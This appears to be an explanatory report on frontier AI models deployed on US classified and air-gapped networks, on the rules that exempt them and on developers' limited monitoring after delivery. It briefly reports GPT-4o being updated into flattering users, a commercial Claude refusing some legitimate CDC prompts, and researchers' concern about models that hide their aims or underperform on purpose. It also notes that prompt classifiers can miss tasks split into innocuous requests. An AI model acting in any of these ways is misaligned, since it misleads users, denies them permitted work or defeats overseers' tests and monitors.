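# Oversight of frontier AI models deployed on classified and air-gapped government systems

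## Which frontier models run on classified systems, and how do they get there?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since 2024 the United States government has run frontier models on classified networks, which carry secret or top-secret information and are open only to people with a government security clearance. Analysts and military staff use the models there to summarise and combine information and to support decisions. Some of the models are government versions, which a developer has trained or configured for government users and which often refuse fewer requests than the public model.

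Oversight of these models means that people other than the immediate users can find out how a model behaves and what officials do with it. Those people include the developer's staff, independent testers, inspectors, legislators, judges and the public. Secrecy limits what all of them can learn. How much each can still learn depends heavily on which network the model runs on, who operates the hardware, and who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and let anyone with a copy run it.

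### Secrecy levels, cloud levels and national security systems

The US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret (Deutsche Welle). The level depends on how much harm officials expect disclosure to do to national security, from "damage" for confidential material to "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. A clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, but they must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their official duties require the particular information. Some material is restricted further, for example through special access programmes, each of which has its own list of approved people. An auditor with a top-secret clearance may therefore have no right to see the records of a given AI project.

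The Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It runs separate networks for different classification levels, including SIPRNet for secret information and JWICS for top secret. It rates cloud environments on a different scale, called impact levels, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify. Level 5, the stricter of the two, also allows data from national security systems, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. Level 6 covers classified information up to secret.

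There are no public definitions for impact levels above 6. The Pentagon's cloud security guide once had a section on services for information above secret, but its editors removed it to avoid confusion, according to the guide's change log, *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Officials still refer to "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Readers who see "Level 7" in a press release can take it to mean roughly top secret, but they have no published standard to check it against.

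Many laws use a different term, "national security system". Under 44 U.S.C. 3552, this includes an information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation runs on its behalf, if the system involves intelligence work, making or breaking codes for national security, directing military forces, or equipment built into a weapon. It also includes a system that is critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission. NIST's *national security system*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists the same functions. The statute also covers any system whose information must stay classified at all times under an executive order or an act of Congress.

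PolicyRisk's *Title 44, §3552* summarises Congress's exclusion of routine business systems for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel. In the statute's text, the exclusion narrows only the "critical to the mission" category, so it does not exempt a system that involves intelligence activities.

The label "national security system" depends on the system and its use, not on the software it runs. A military command system that runs Claude is covered, but a public website that runs the same model is not. An unclassified network can also be a national security system if it carries military commands, which is why Level 5 allows such data. Many civilian AI rules exempt national security systems, so the label can matter as much for oversight as the classification marking.

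### Three ways to supply a model

A government office can use a frontier model through a commercial service, a classified cloud, or a copy of the weights on an isolated machine.

With a commercial service, the weights stay on servers that belong to the developer or its cloud provider, and the user sends and receives text over the internet. Before agencies can use such a service for sensitive work, it needs authorisation under FedRAMP, the government-wide programme that checks the security of cloud services. The Pentagon adds its own requirements for Levels 4 and 5. Claude gained approval for both levels in June 2025, which was the highest approval available for unclassified material but did not permit use on secret networks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order, a ruling in a lawsuit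 between Anthropic and the Pentagon, gives an unusually detailed account of how a model enters defence systems.

A classified cloud is a set of data centres that a company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft runs for the government, on a network that only cleared users can reach. A copy of the weights goes into that cloud. Several approvals have to line up before anyone can use it:

- **The cloud.** Assessors start from the strictest FedRAMP baseline, then apply extra Pentagon controls and a further set for classified information, as Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* sets out.
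- **The supplier.** A company that supports classified projects needs a clearance of its own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance.
- **The model.** The developer hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations, in which they give the model prompts that mimic real work and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses.
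- **The whole system.** An official accepts the remaining security risk and authorises operation, a step known as security accreditation.

Staff then usually meet the model inside other software. Claude reached many military users through Maven, a toolkit from the data-analysis company Palantir.

The district court's account of these steps rests largely on declarations from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it keeps little control. The declarations are more credible than a company's statements usually are, because the government had good reason to contest them and did not rebut them. According to the same evidence, a deployed Claude model is static, so Anthropic cannot patch it and has to train a new model to replace it. Each replacement goes through testing again, so users on a classified network may work with an older model than the public does until the new one is approved.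 Scientific American quoted one specialist who said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Some classified cloud arrangements give the developer a larger role. OpenAI has described one in which it runs the safety stack (the filters, classifiers and monitoring around a model) and its engineers with security clearances work with the government. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also rules out deployment on edge devices, which are hardware in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer.

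Developers put a model on an isolated system by delivering its weights to a computer run by the government or one of its laboratories. The clearest public example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an Exponential View newsletter essay, an OpenAI representative arrived there in May 2025 with armed security officers and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model. The essay's broader claim, that a frontier model can only enter a classified system on foot, holds only for strictly air-gapped systems, which have no connection to the public internet or to less protected networks. Some other classified networks accept files through one-way transfer devices.

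Venado differs from a classified cloud because a laboratory, rather than a cloud company, operates the hardware that stores the weights. The term "air-gapped" does not distinguish the two, since a classified cloud can also be air-gapped.

### Deployments from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Microsoft disclosed that it had placed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model could read files there but could not learn from them. US intelligence and defence agencies also began to use Claude in 2024, and Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to supply it. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, calls Claude the first frontier model inside classified government networks, which appears to conflict with Microsoft's announcement. One possible explanation is that Microsoft's service still had to pass the agencies'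 testing and accreditation when it was announced, so Claude may have been the first in working use.

Deployment widened in 2025. In March the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In May the o3 weights went to Los Alamos. By July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's two-year agreement covered integrating AI across the department. In August the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, the legislature and the judiciary.

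The Pentagon had contracted with four suppliers, but Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, later said that it had relied on a single model for its classified networks. He was explaining why the department needed others, Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

That reliance became a problem for the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop two limits from its usage policy, the contractual list of uses it forbids. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified deployment the same day. In a 2 March update, OpenAI said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement.

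Replacing Claude took much longer than signing a new supplier. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the transition would take more than a month to begin. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that US forces were using Anthropic's tools in operations in Iran at the time.

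On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their technology at Levels 6 and 7. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes that SpaceX now includes xAI, which develops the Grok models. The War Department's official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but their businesses differ. Oracle and Amazon Web Services are relevant here mainly as hosts, NVIDIA is best known for chips, and Reflection is a startup that makes open models.

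The announcement is also weak evidence of which models were running on classified systems that day. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising the details of their contracts. The Pentagon did not say when the models would become available, and it did not name any model versions in its release.

Better evidence came on 10 September, nine days after the 180 days ran out, when Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. He was in charge of the change and so not a neutral judge of quality, but his remark indicates that Maven users were using OpenAI's and xAI's models.

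The Pentagon's break with Anthropic may not have been complete. In the spring of 2026, news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities that the company had not released to the public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited such reports in its ruling and found the government's interest in Mythos hard to reconcile with its stated fear of Anthropic as a supplier.

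### GenAI.mil and the unclassified side

Much of the publicity about military AI concerns GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal for chatting with commercial models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal opened with Gemini in December 2025, that ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, and that all three are cleared for Level 5. ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The portal is used mostly for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

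GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's classified deployments are easy to confuse because the Pentagon presents them together. Its May release on classified networks gave user numbers only for GenAI.mil, which 1.3 million people had used in five months. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that by September the figure was 1.7 million out of a workforce of about 3 million, with roughly half a million using it nearly every day. None of these figures measures use on secret networks.

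The separation may change. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said in September that the department would extend frontier models to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes. With each move, fewer people would be allowed to see how the models perform.

### Allied governments

Allied governments have published more about the clouds that could host frontier models than about the models themselves. Australia announced in July 2024 that Amazon Web Services would build a top-secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies. NATO's communications agency chose an air-gapped Google cloud in November 2025 for the alliance's analysis and training centre in Poland. France came closer to naming a model when its armed forces ministry announced an agreement in January 2026 with the French developer Mistral, whose software was to run on French-controlled infrastructure. None of the three announcements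 identified a particular frontier model running on a classified network.

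## Which AI rules apply to national security systems, and which exempt them?

Most American rules on the government's own use of AI exempt national security systems, a legal category that covers intelligence, military command and weapons. From October 2024, a separate set of White House rules covered AI on those systems. President Trump rescinded them on 5 June 2026 through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a new policy within 90 days. No such policy appears to be public as of early December 2026. An older Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons remains in force, but it does not apply to most of what a language model does on a classified network.

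### Civilian rules and public inventories

The main civilian rule is M-25-21, a memo that the White House budget office, OMB, sent to agencies in April 2025. It replaced a Biden-era memo, M-24-10, and kept much of its structure. M-25-21 does not cover AI that an agency uses as a component of a national security system. NSPM-11 cites it as an example of the governance requirements for "non-national security systems".

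M-25-21 sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment before using it. After that, it must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, ensure that a person can intervene, and give people a way to appeal decisions that harm them. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices in writing but must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary.

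Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. These inventories are the public's main official record of where the government uses AI and for what. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to produce one. Other agencies can leave out uses on national security systems, and can withhold an entry if publishing it would conflict with law or government policy. The requirement covers only part of some departments. For example, the Department of Homeland Security publishes an inventory, but its intelligence office belongs to the intelligence community.

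The inventory exemption is therefore wider than the exemption from the rest of the memo. A Pentagon chatbot that answers payroll questions is not part of a national security system, so the testing duties can apply to it, but the Pentagon does not have to tell the public that it exists. The same would be true of routine office work on GenAI.mil, if the portal is not itself a national security system.

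### The 2024 memorandum and framework

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. In the White House's words, it committed the government to protecting "human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety" in its use of AI. A companion White House document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the working rules. DataGuidance, a legal research service, describes the framework as the national security counterpart of M-24-10 and says it applied to new and existing AI that the government developed, used or procured.

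The framework sorted uses by risk. It prohibited some outright, including:

- tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- inferring a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
- circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- removing the human from actions critical to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons.

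This list was less strict than it looks. Several entries banned only what was already illegal, such as "unlawfully" suppressing free speech. Others allowed a use under certain conditions. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, provided that it had tested the system rigorously and that trained staff oversaw the estimates. However, the warning label on AI-written intelligence and the rule on nuclear decisions went beyond existing law.

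High-impact uses, the category below prohibited ones, included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and relying on AI alone to produce finished intelligence. Agencies had to assess the risks of these uses, test the systems in realistic conditions, have people outside the development team evaluate them, and keep monitoring them. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that staff also had to learn to watch for the systems' errors instead of trusting them blindly, and that the rules included reporting channels and whistleblower protections.

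An agency's chief AI officer could waive some or all of these safeguards in writing, but had to review each waiver at least once a year. Each agency also had to list its high-impact uses annually, including those under a waiver, and send the list to the president's national security adviser. The rules were public, but agencies did not have to publish their lists.

### What NSPM-11 changed

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" most naturally includes it, since the White House published the framework and the memorandum together. Both remained in force for the first 16 months of Trump's second term, but neither is in force now.

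The new memorandum covers the "national security enterprise": the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that builds or uses national security systems or otherwise plays a part in national security. It directs them to test AI and to adopt AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It bars them from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads remain accountable. The memorandum contains no list of high-impact uses, no minimum practices and no inventory.

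The White House left others to write the details. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for these networks, and OMB were to jointly issue a policy on AI governance, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The policy and a classified annex on sensitive matters were due by 3 September 2026. A joint strategy on AI risk and a set of standard testing methods were due a month later, with the testing methods to be published "where appropriate".

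Commentators disagree about whether all this loosens or tightens the rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little idea of how to protect rights and offers nothing to replace the framework. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees "restraints and guardrails" in it, citing the testing requirement and the ban on unlawful surveillance. They use different baselines. Klare compares NSPM-11 with the Trump administration's earlier directives, which emphasised removing restrictions. The public rules are thinner than those in the 2024 framework, which already required testing and spelled out what it involved. The ban on unlawful surveillance also adds little, because agencies already have to obey the law.

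The new policy could restore much of what was removed. Under NSPM-11, it should "maximize consistency" with civilian requirements such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". This standard is looser than the one for cybersecurity, where a companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, sets requirements for national security systems that equal or exceed those for other federal systems.

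Until the policy appears, it is unclear what individual agencies are doing. The rescission took effect at once, but under NSPM-11, agencies are to rewrite their own policies only after the new guidance comes out, so some may still be following internal procedures they wrote for the old framework.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 is the best-known American rule on military AI, although it predates frontier models. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems".

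The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

The directive would apply to a frontier model built into a drone that selects and attacks targets. It excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a model that summarises intercepted messages, even if an officer uses the summary to choose a target. To address this gap, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discusses treating a software-driven "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Just Security's *The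 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for the smaller change of tightening existing terms.

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, and no new text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to consult. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hasty revision. He asked what protections would apply if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement.

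The directive is public, but outsiders can learn very little about how the Pentagon applies it. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

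### Intelligence Community Directive 505

Directive 505 sets the Director of National Intelligence's policy on AI for the intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan ordered an intelligence community "Standard on AI Assurance" under this directive. Assurance here means evidence that a system works as intended and that its operators can control it.

Such a standard would fill a gap. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, point out that existing defence frameworks already require AI to be "reliable" and "governable" (operators can shut it off when it misbehaves). But agencies lack direction on how to test for either. Pistillo and Stix, who work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, want the standard to require tests for models that conceal their aims or deliberately underperform. Apollo specialises in such tests,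 so they have an interest in the recommendation, but the gap they describe exists regardless.

The standard was still pending in October 2025, and there is no public sign that it has been issued since. This is weaker evidence that it hasn't been issued than it would be for a civilian rule, because the intelligence agencies can adopt a standard without publishing it.

### The European exclusions

European law exempts AI by purpose, whereas American law exempts it by system. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. If an intelligence service's system also goes to the police for ordinary law enforcement, its use is no longer exclusive, and the Act applies to the police use.

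The exclusion also refers to AI *systems*, while the Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose *models*. A company that sells a frontier model on the European market therefore keeps its duties as a model developer even if it also sells to a defence ministry. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a version trained for one ministry and never sold to anyone else.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a country need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty also excludes national defence, with no such condition.

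Both texts leave the rules for AI in national security to each country's domestic law, so a European intelligence service may have more or fewer AI duties than an American one, depending on its country.

### One model in two agencies

Suppose a benefits agency and an intelligence agency use the same model to summarise documents. The benefits agency uses it on medical files for staff who decide disability claims, and the intelligence agency uses it on intercepted messages for analysts who report on suspected foreign agents. This is realistic, since Anthropic has supplied Claude to intelligence agencies and offered it to civilian ones.

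| Duty | Benefits agency | Intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|
| List the use in a public inventory | Yes, every year | No |
| Test before use | Yes, if the summaries are a principal basis for decisions | Yes, but only in general terms under NSPM-11 |
| Write an impact assessment | Yes, on the same condition | No published requirement since June 2026 |
| Offer an appeal to the people affected | Yes, on the same condition | No |
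| Disclose waivers | Yes, to OMB and in a public summary | No published procedure since June 2026 |
| Protect the information | Yes, under privacy law and rules for sensitive unclassified data | Yes, under classification rules |
| Follow Directive 3000.09 | No | No, because the system is not a weapon |

The full list does not automatically apply to the benefits agency. If its staff used the model only to summarise internal policy papers, the use would go in the inventory but would probably not count as high-impact.

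Information protection is the one area where both agencies have recent official guidance. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the classification system. In March 2026, it issued a notice on handling classified and controlled unclassified information with AI tools (ISOO, 2026). Such guidance covers who may see the data and where it may go, so an agency could follow it fully and still use a model that produces inaccurate summaries.

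Before June 2026, more rules would have applied to the agency's use of the model for intelligence. The 2024 framework would have barred the agency from circulating a report based solely on the model's output without a warning. It would also have required testing, outside evaluation and monitoring if the model was the sole means of producing finished intelligence.

The practical difference is who can catch the model's mistakes. If the model leaves a diagnosis out of a summary and the claim is refused, the claimant may appeal and point to the missing page. But if it attributes a message to the wrong person in a report, that person will probably never learn that the report exists, so the agency's own staff have to catch the error.

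### Arguments for and against the exemption

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for the exemption. If a public inventory listed an agency's model for translating a particular dialect, adversaries would learn whom the agency is listening to. Even an unremarkable list could reveal gaps, such as the lack of an AI tool for a certain task.

Supporters can also point out that national security agencies are already bound by other rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 regulate how they collect and use information, and the law of armed conflict regulates the use of force. Civilian AI rules might duplicate or conflict with these. The Trump administration also objects on grounds of speed, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the Biden memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

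Secrecy is a strong reason not to publish inventories, but a much weaker reason to exempt systems from testing and minimum practices, which an agency can carry out in secret. Under the 2024 framework, published rules applied to classified systems, and inventories went to the White House but not to the public. This showed that the government can publish the rules for a system while keeping the system itself secret.

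Existing law is also an imperfect substitute, because legislators wrote most of it to govern what officials do, and it seldom addresses whether their software is accurate. In emails from its negotiations with the Pentagon, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

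The main objection to separate rules is that the executive branch can keep them secret, waive them or withdraw them. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, so the public cannot know everything that it requires. Under the 2024 framework, the official who granted waivers worked for the agency that wanted them. A presidential memorandum ended that framework in one sentence, three months before its replacement was due.

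Civilian AI rules share some of these weaknesses. OMB can rewrite M-25-21 as it rewrote M-24-10, and agencies grant their own waivers. But outsiders can see those waivers and notice when a rule disappears, and Congress requires agencies by law to keep an inventory. Congress could do the same for national security systems. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If those rules became law, a president could not rescind them by memorandum.

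## What can a developer see and change once its model is on a classified network?

A developer can see and change far less on a classified network than for its commercial customers, though how much less depends on the agreement. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov and had no way to alter or stop the model, according to findings that the government did not dispute in a California federal court. OpenAI says that it runs and updates its own filters on the Pentagon's classified cloud and that its staff with security clearances are involved. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account, and they know even less about the arrangements with Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

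### Monitoring for commercial users

A developer that offers its model as an online service can watch how people use it. Prompts pass through classifiers, which are usually smaller models trained to spot dangerous or forbidden requests. If they detect one, the system may block the answer or flag the account for review. The developer also usually stores conversations for a time, so its staff can review what a suspicious user asked and look for other accounts that behave the same way. If they find misuse, they can close the accounts.

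Anthropic described one such investigation in November 2025. Its staff had noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to a group they believed was working for the Chinese state. The group was using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified organisations the group had attacked. It then built better classifiers to catch similar campaigns.

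Developers can also correct a faulty model quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. After complaints, the company restored the previous version within days.

Developers can't see some commercial use either. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer keeps no logs, and customers who use a model through another company's cloud may never send their prompts to the developer. In those cases the developer relies on others to report problems. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Once Anthropic learned of this, it worked with outside partners and the government to fix it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

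### Claude Gov after delivery

The same court's August 2026 order contains the most detailed public findings on what a developer can do after it hands over a model for classified use. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: the model's training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov has only a limited version of the real-time safeguards. A monitor scores prompts for risk and records the scores, but Anthropic cannot read them, and the monitor cannot block a prompt or affect the model's answer.

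Anthropic cannot view the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, which stays the same until a new one replaces it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy for Pentagon work as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

If an analyst asks Claude Gov to do something the policy forbids, the monitor may record a high score, but only the model's training determines whether it answers or refuses, and Anthropic will not find out which it did. There appears to be no public information on whether anyone in the government reads the scores.

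These findings rely heavily on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The government's lawyers did not rebut his account of remote access, and they relied on another part of the declaration, which describes how the Pentagon tests new models.

Anthropic sometimes heard about particular uses of Claude. One of its executives questioned a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to press coverage in the court record, reports Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. How the executive learned of Claude's role is unclear, but it cannot have been from the prompts.

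Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, cited that question as a sign of the company's hostility, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. A developer without logs can learn about problems only by asking its partners and customers, and this episode gives other developers a reason not to ask.

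Most of a developer's influence therefore comes before delivery. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of values. This training is part of the weights, so it stays with the model on a classified network, but Anthropic has to guess in advance how it will work in practice. Users will probably complain if the training makes the model too cautious, but they have little reason to complain if it makes the model too permissive.

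### OpenAI's safety stack and cleared staff

OpenAI described a much larger role for itself when it announced its Pentagon agreement in February 2026. It runs the safety stack, keeps "full discretion" over it, and can update the classifiers. Its cleared engineers work with government users, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

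If the account is accurate, OpenAI has several powers that Anthropic lacked. However, the contract passages OpenAI published cover only how the Pentagon may use the models. They do not mention the safety stack, access to logs or OpenAI's staff. The closest they come is a reference to "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The public therefore has only OpenAI's claim that the contract protects these features, and cannot tell whether the Pentagon could later insist on changing them.

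Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that OpenAI did not identify what kind of contract it had signed, and concludes that any analysis is incomplete without that information and the full text. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe parts of the published language. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety stack "safety theater". Neither is neutral, since Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Their doubts are a reason to ask for the contract, but not evidence that the safety stack fails.

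### What "independently verify" can mean

At a minimum, OpenAI could verify compliance by running classifiers inside the classified network. These can work well when the wording of a request reveals its purpose, as with a request for instructions to make nerve gas. They are much less suited to OpenAI's red lines. Suppose a user asks the model to list every phone that was near a certain address on two dates. The text may not show whether the phones belong to Americans or whether a court approved the search. OpenAI's contract prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, and a classifier cannot reliably infer intent from a prompt.

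The problem is worse when the model runs inside other software. A program such as Maven could divide a large task into many small requests, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

To settle a doubtful case, someone would have to read the logs and probably ask the users what they were doing. A log that contains classified material is also classified, so the government decides who may read it. OpenAI has not said how many cleared staff it has, whether they can read the logs, or whether they can choose which logs to read. Its engineers are also there to help users do their work, which is a different job from auditing them.

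A cleared researcher who found a violation would have trouble reporting it. They could not describe it to uncleared colleagues, and the executives with the power to end the contract might not have access to the details. In the worst case, those executives would have to decide whether to end the Pentagon contract after being told only that something was wrong. They could not explain the decision to the public, and no outsider could repeat the check.

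"Independently" therefore overstates what OpenAI can do. The company may use its own tools and judgement, but the government controls access to the evidence and to most of the people who could act on it. Still, cleared staff inside the network can notice a worrying pattern and raise it with officials on the spot. Anthropic had no equivalent for Claude Gov once the model was in use.

### What is public about the other suppliers

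Of the remaining agreements, Google's is the best known because of a leak. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through its own source that the agreement allowed "all lawful use", but attributed the terms on safety settings to The Information.

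According to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, the contract reportedly states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Reuters could not verify the report.

Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the same terms. He wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, which suggests some inside knowledge, but he may have learned the terms from the press. If the reports are right, Google and OpenAI may have similar technical access to their filters, but the two arrangements would differ in who decides how strict the filters are.

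Much less is known about xAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported only that the company had agreed to run Grok on the classified cloud.

Warren (2026) complained in a July letter to the defense secretary that the Pentagon had revealed nothing about its May agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full text of each contract and asked whether the terms were the same for all eight.

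Microsoft and Amazon both run classified clouds that host other companies' models, so their cleared staff may have more direct access to the logs than the developer does. Because the terms are missing, it is also unknown what those staff can see and what they are allowed to pass on.

### Developer powers compared

The table below compares the three ways of supplying a model. The classified cloud has two rows because Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements differ so much.

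| Arrangement | See individual uses | See aggregate patterns | Update | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | Yes, unless the contract or hosting platform prevents it | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, sometimes within days | Yes, by blocking requests or closing accounts |
| Classified cloud, Claude Gov | No | No, apart from what customers report | Only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon must approve | No, but Anthropic can decline to supply new models |
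| Classified cloud, OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Classifiers: yes, according to OpenAI. Model: unknown | OpenAI says it can end the contract after a breach. Power to shut the model down: unknown |
| Isolated machine, such as Venado | Not remotely. Access for cleared staff on site: unknown | Unknown | Only by delivering new files | Not remotely. Right to recall the weights: unknown |

A similar row for Google would be almost entirely "unknown", except that Google reportedly has to change its filters when the government asks. Even less is known about xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

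A developer can refuse to supply new models, which gives it leverage because a model that isn't replaced soon falls behind. At a hearing in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit remarked that the AI available three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But refusing to supply new models does little to stop a particular misuse, because the existing copy keeps running.

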